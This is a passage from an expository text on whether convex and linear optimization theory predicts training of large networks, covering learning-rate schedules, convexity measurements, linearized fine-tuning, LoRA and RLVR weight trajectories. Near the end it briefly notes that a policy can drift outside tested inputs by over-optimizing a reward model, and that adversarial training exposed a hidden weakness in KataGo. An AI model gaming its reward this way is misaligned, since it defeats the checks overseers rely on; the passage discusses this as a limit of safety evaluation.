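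In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly.

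## Where convex theory predicts the training of large networks

Bob improved only slowly in the last of those experiments, and no theorem about debate predicts how fast he should have learned. The most developed theory of training speed assumes convex losses, which deep networks don't have. It still closely predicts some features of language-model training, and a linear approximation describes some fine-tuning almost as well.

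### Loss curves that follow a convex bound

The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps in gradient descent, and a schedule changes it during training. The popular cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually, following half a cosine wave. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), holds the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss suddenly drops.

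Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared real loss curves with a bound for convex losses. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to some reference point, such as the nearest minimum, G a limit on the size of the gradients, and γ the base learning rate. After T steps, the expected loss exceeds the loss at the reference point by at most

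D²·A/γ + G²·B·γ,

where A and B depend only on the schedule and on T. Larger steps shrink the first term because they cover the distance sooner. They increase the second because each gradient comes from a random batch of data and is noisy. With the best γ, the bound is 2DG√(AB). For D = G = 1 and 10,000 steps, that is about 0.033 for a constant rate, 0.022 for wsd with a cooldown over the last 20% of steps, 0.021 for cosine and 0.020 for a rate that falls linearly from the start.

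The bound over a whole run closely resembles the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter Llama-type language model, including the sudden drop. The resemblance depends on using a bound for the current weights, since the more common kind of bound, for the best weights so far, doesn't resemble the curves.

Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to choose learning rates. When they extended a run of 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000, they followed the theory in cutting the learning rate to 52.5% or 37.5% of its original value. In models with 124 and 210 million parameters, this lowered the final loss by around 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. The gain is small, but reaching the same loss at the old rate would have taken 6% to 7% more training. The theory also implied that switching from a 20% cooldown to a linear decline should double the best learning rate. In the 124-million-parameter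 model, the best rate almost exactly doubled, and the loss fell from 2.966 to 2.954.

*Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) keeps the form of the bound but fits its constants to data. With a well-chosen schedule, the predicted final loss is a floor plus a constant divided by √T. For a 2-billion-parameter model whose losses were already public, the fit is 2.178 + 36,200/√(number of tokens), which gives a loss of 2.54 after 10 billion tokens and 2.36 after 40 billion. In the paper's own GPT-2 runs, the law extrapolated to training 80 times as long and models 70 times as large. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports the same square-root decay for a different optimizer and uses early losses to predict later ones in a 500-billion-token run.

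Theory for linear models can also predict pretraining loss. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) fitted a formula from kernel theory to a language model's loss under one learning-rate schedule, and the formula then predicted the loss curves under two others. A schedule designed with the formula gave a 1-billion-parameter model a lower final loss than the three standard schedules.

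### Convexity measured during training

The simplest convex bounds limit the average loss over a training run, and their proof relies on one inequality. For a convex loss L and a reference point w*,

L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ∇L(w)·(w − w*).

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, added up each side of the inequality over a training run and divided the right total by the left. They call the result the convexity ratio. It is at least 1 for a convex loss. If it is a positive number K below 1, the proof still works, but the bound grows by a factor of 1/K.

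The loss log(1 + w²), for example, isn't convex because it curves downwards beyond w = 1. At w = 10, the slope times the distance to the minimum is 1.98, and the loss is 4.62 above its minimum. The ratio of these two numbers is 0.43, while a convex loss would have a ratio of at least 1. The ratio is higher everywhere closer to the minimum, so if training stays between −10 and 10, the convex bound is too optimistic by a factor of at most 2.3.

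For reference points, Tran and colleagues used the final weights of earlier runs.

| Training run | Convexity ratio | Effect on the convex bound |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images | Above 0.5 | At most doubles |
| BERT language model | Between 0.1 and 1 | Grows up to tenfold |
| GPT-2 language model | Negative | Proof fails |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet images | Negative | Proof fails |

A negative ratio means that the gradients, taken together, pointed the weights away from the reference point. Yet GPT-2's loss looked convex on average from one step to the next. Convexity over short distances is therefore weak evidence that the proof applies to the whole run.

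Replacing convexity with *smoothness*, the weaker assumption used in many theorems about non-convex losses, didn't help. Smoothness limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. In many runs the measured limits were between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and they rose when the learning rate fell. The standard smooth analysis also implies that, at the end of a step, the loss should on average still be falling in the direction of that step. In almost every deep-learning run it was rising. Tran and colleagues suggest that the weights bounce between the walls of a narrow ravine in the loss while still making progress along it.

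### Why the bound can work when its premise fails

Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for the match, but several facts make it less mysterious.

Bu and colleagues point out that the proof needs the convexity inequality to hold only between each point on the training path and w*, and between pairs of points on the path. The second condition lets the bound cover the current weights instead of an average. In Schaipp and colleagues' version, w* can be any point, but Tran and colleagues tried only one w* per run, so the first condition might hold for GPT-2 with a different choice.

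Many of the predictions also don't depend on the unknown constants D and G. At the best learning rate, every schedule's bound is proportional to DG, so changing DG doesn't change the order of the four bounds above.

The sudden drop in loss under the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule probably has the same cause in convex and non-convex problems. Large steps with noisy gradients keep the weights bouncing above the bottom of a valley in the loss, and smaller steps let them settle. Schaipp and colleagues saw the same drop in a convex problem with only two variables. The drop also appeared in a numerical lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it isn't an artefact of a loose upper bound.

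A fit with free constants is weaker evidence than a prediction without them. Bu and colleagues say that their fitted constants no longer have their original meaning, and the values support this. The fitted loss floor is 2.016 for a model with 3.0 billion parameters but 2.106 for one with 4.5 billion, although the larger model should be able to reach a lower loss. For the largest model, they fitted two constants to only three runs. The law also fails to predict test loss when a model badly overfits. Convex theory predicts that the best learning rate falls as T^(−0.5), but Bu and colleagues list earlier studies with exponents between 0.125 and 0.70, and some that found no dependence on T.

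### Fine-tuning as a linear problem

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already do much of the task, so the linearized regime is more plausible there than in pretraining. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), using RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class.

Malladi and colleagues first checked whether a linear method based on the tangent kernel reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. They then checked whether the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant. Eight tasks consistently passed. The thresholds were chosen by hand, and requiring only half of the improvement is lenient.

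The prompt strongly affected how closely the kernel method matched fine-tuning. In classifying film reviews with 16 examples per class, the kernel method was 88.3% accurate and fine-tuning 89.0%. In classifying types of question, where the prompt was just a colon, the kernel method was 56.0% accurate and fine-tuning 80.3%. This fits the paper's theorem, which says that very wide networks behave linearly in fine-tuning if the pretrained model, given the prompt, can already nearly solve the task.

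Later tests are broadly consistent with this. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but barely changed in direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. A change in size alone affects how fast the model learns, but not how similar examples are relative to one another.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep RoBERTa-base in the linearized regime by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. On a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty coefficient of 10 reduced the weights' movement from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap between the outputs of the real and linearized models from 1.47 to 1.12, with no real loss of accuracy. A coefficient of 50 lowered accuracy by about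 five points.

The effect was less regular on film reviews, where a penalty coefficient of 0.1 widened the gap from 2.79 to 3.40, although the weights moved less. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, so it doesn't rule this out. That limit also keeps growing with training time, so it is of little use for long runs.

Feature learning remains the clearest limit of the linear account, because a linearized network can only reweight features that it had at the start.

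### Low-rank adapters

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 768 by 768 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Even if the loss were convex in W, it would not be convex in A and B, for the same reason that it isn't convex in the two weights of the product aw.

Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning is in the linearized regime and r is large enough, LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning and so learns nearly the same function. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) goes beyond that regime. It assumes that full fine-tuning has a low-rank global minimum and that the curvature of the loss meets certain conditions. Any point where LoRA training can settle is then either a global minimum with a small,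 low-rank correction or a spurious solution with a large, high-rank one. An engineer could therefore look for spurious solutions by measuring the size and rank of BA.

Spare rank helps because an unused column of B and row of A are both zero, like the saddle point a = w = 0. If a better correction exists and the loss is close to convex in W, moving both away from zero together can lower the loss. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to cross-entropy. It proves that enough extra rank removes the spurious minima, and that the amount needed depends on a constant measured from the fine-tuning data.

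These results concern optimization and assume that a good low-rank correction exists. If the rank r is too small, the adapter may not be able to represent the right policy, which is the problem Gopalan and colleagues found for DPO.

### Long reinforcement-learning runs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path over time. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, where 1 means a perfect line. Typical values in supervised fine-tuning were around 0.4. The log-probabilities of the model's outputs also changed steadily, and the pattern held for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

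These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a pure random walk fitted against time has an average R² of about 0.44. A straight path is also different from the linearized regime, in which the outputs are linear in the *weights*. Wang and colleagues give a theorem connecting the two, but it assumes the linearized regime.

Extrapolation is a harder test. Extending the line through steps 0 and 300 gave predicted models whose accuracy on competition mathematics improved until about step 900 and then fell. Alternating between real training and extrapolation worked better, and needed 180 real steps to match the accuracy that ordinary training reached after 1,100.

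Other studies disagree about how long training follows a straight line. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) predicts later models by moving each weight matrix in a single direction at constant speed. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) used ten checkpoints to predict the next five and found that some parameters did not follow a line, so linear predictions got worse late in training. Both could be right if these parameters have little effect on accuracy.

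*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for the linearized regime. It compared tangent kernels and internal features before and after training. The features drifted less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that the linearized model is a good approximation. The kernel measurements used one 3-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the approximation holds for much longer runs that teach new skills.

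### Which kinds of prediction hold up

Convex and linear theory does better on some kinds of prediction than on others. The table includes a few results from earlier experiments on alignment methods.

| Kind of prediction | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | Forecasts of RLHF's response to reward edits had the right sign in all 20 cases | A weak penalty moved a fine-tuned model further from its linearization |
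| Ranking of methods | A linear decline beat a 20% cooldown | Forecast rankings of altered reward models reversed late in training |
| Scaling with data | Loss fell as 1/√(tokens) | The law missed test loss under severe overfitting |
| Exact constants | The best learning rate doubled between two schedules | A KL penalty implied a multiplier of 200, but the fitted ones were 41 to 49 |
| Worst-case guarantee | None, since no set of experiments can confirm one | Students exceeded the weak-to-strong bound in all 24 molecule tests |

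In the case where convex theory correctly predicts an exact constant, it predicts a ratio, in which the unknown quantities cancel. Predicting absolute sizes has generally required constants fitted to the same kind of training run.

### Checks on a trained model

**Distance from the linearized model.** This check uses the starting and final weights to compare the linearized model's output with the real model's on each test input. It takes about as much compute as running the model a few times. If fine-tuning raised a reward gap from 0 to 2 and the linearized model gives 1.9, the approximation misses 5% of the change on that input. Comparing the kernels before and after training shows whether the features also changed. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues needed only 32 examples to estimate a kernel, which took between half a minute and about four minutes.

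**Loss along a line.** One can test for convexity by averaging the weights of two trained models in different proportions and plotting the loss. If the loss rises above the straight line between the two end values, it is not convex in the weights. Two runs from different random starts will often fail this test because their hidden units are in a different order, so runs from the same pretrained model make a fairer comparison. A flat loss curve is encouraging but covers only one direction. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), moving along the line through two versions of a code-writing model gradually made one kind of failure less common and another more common. This continued well past both versions, until the model's output collapsed.

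This doesn't show whether the hypothesis class is convex, which the weak-to-strong theorem assumes. To test that, one can average the two models' *outputs* and train a third model of the same architecture to imitate the average. If the third model succeeds, the average lies close to the class, but a failure may be due to poor training rather than to the average lying far from the class.

Researchers can get an upper limit on the best achievable error, meaning how far the truth lies from the model class, by training the same architecture on the best labels available and testing it on new examples. Without true labels, they can use a known artificial reward instead, but the result then applies only to that reward.

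**Sensitivity to resampling.** If runs on the same data with different random seeds disagree on new inputs, either the training objective does not determine a single function or training does not reliably find it. If the seeds agree but a fresh sample from the same distribution changes the fitted function, there is too little data. If the fitted function changes with the input distribution even when data is plentiful, the model is probably misspecified. For example, the best-fitting line for y = x² depends on which values of x are sampled.

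All four checks cover only the inputs and weights tested. A policy can later move outside that range by producing unusual responses, as happens when it over-optimizes a reward model.

### A guide to experiments or false assurance

Some researchers consider a theorem with false premises a good source of hypotheses. Schaipp and colleagues propose using their bound to test learning-rate schedules before paying for training. If a schedule chosen this way is bad, the engineer sees a higher loss and has wasted some computing time. Theorists can also relax the premises one at a time, and a conclusion that still holds after each change deserves more trust than one that needs every premise.

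The opposing worry is that people will trust claims because of a proof that doesn't support them. A factor that the theorem leaves out may matter more than those it includes. For example, in a proof that assumes infinitely small steps, training may leave a saddle point on one side, while real steps take it to the other. Matches between theory and training are also easier to notice and publish than mismatches. Tran and colleagues conclude that none of the assumptions they tested reliably captures how well optimization works, and want theorists to measure the quantities their proofs use.

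A theorem's errors are more dangerous when they are hard to notice. A bad learning rate shows up in the loss within hours. In the example based on Bengio and colleagues' work, a bound on the probability of harm falls from 50% to 1% because the true theory is missing from the model class, yet every ordinary prediction remains accurate. KataGo's self-play also gave little sign of the weakness that researchers found by training opponents against it. Safety claims like these need direct tests of their premises, because the harm may already have happened by the time the conclusion visibly fails.
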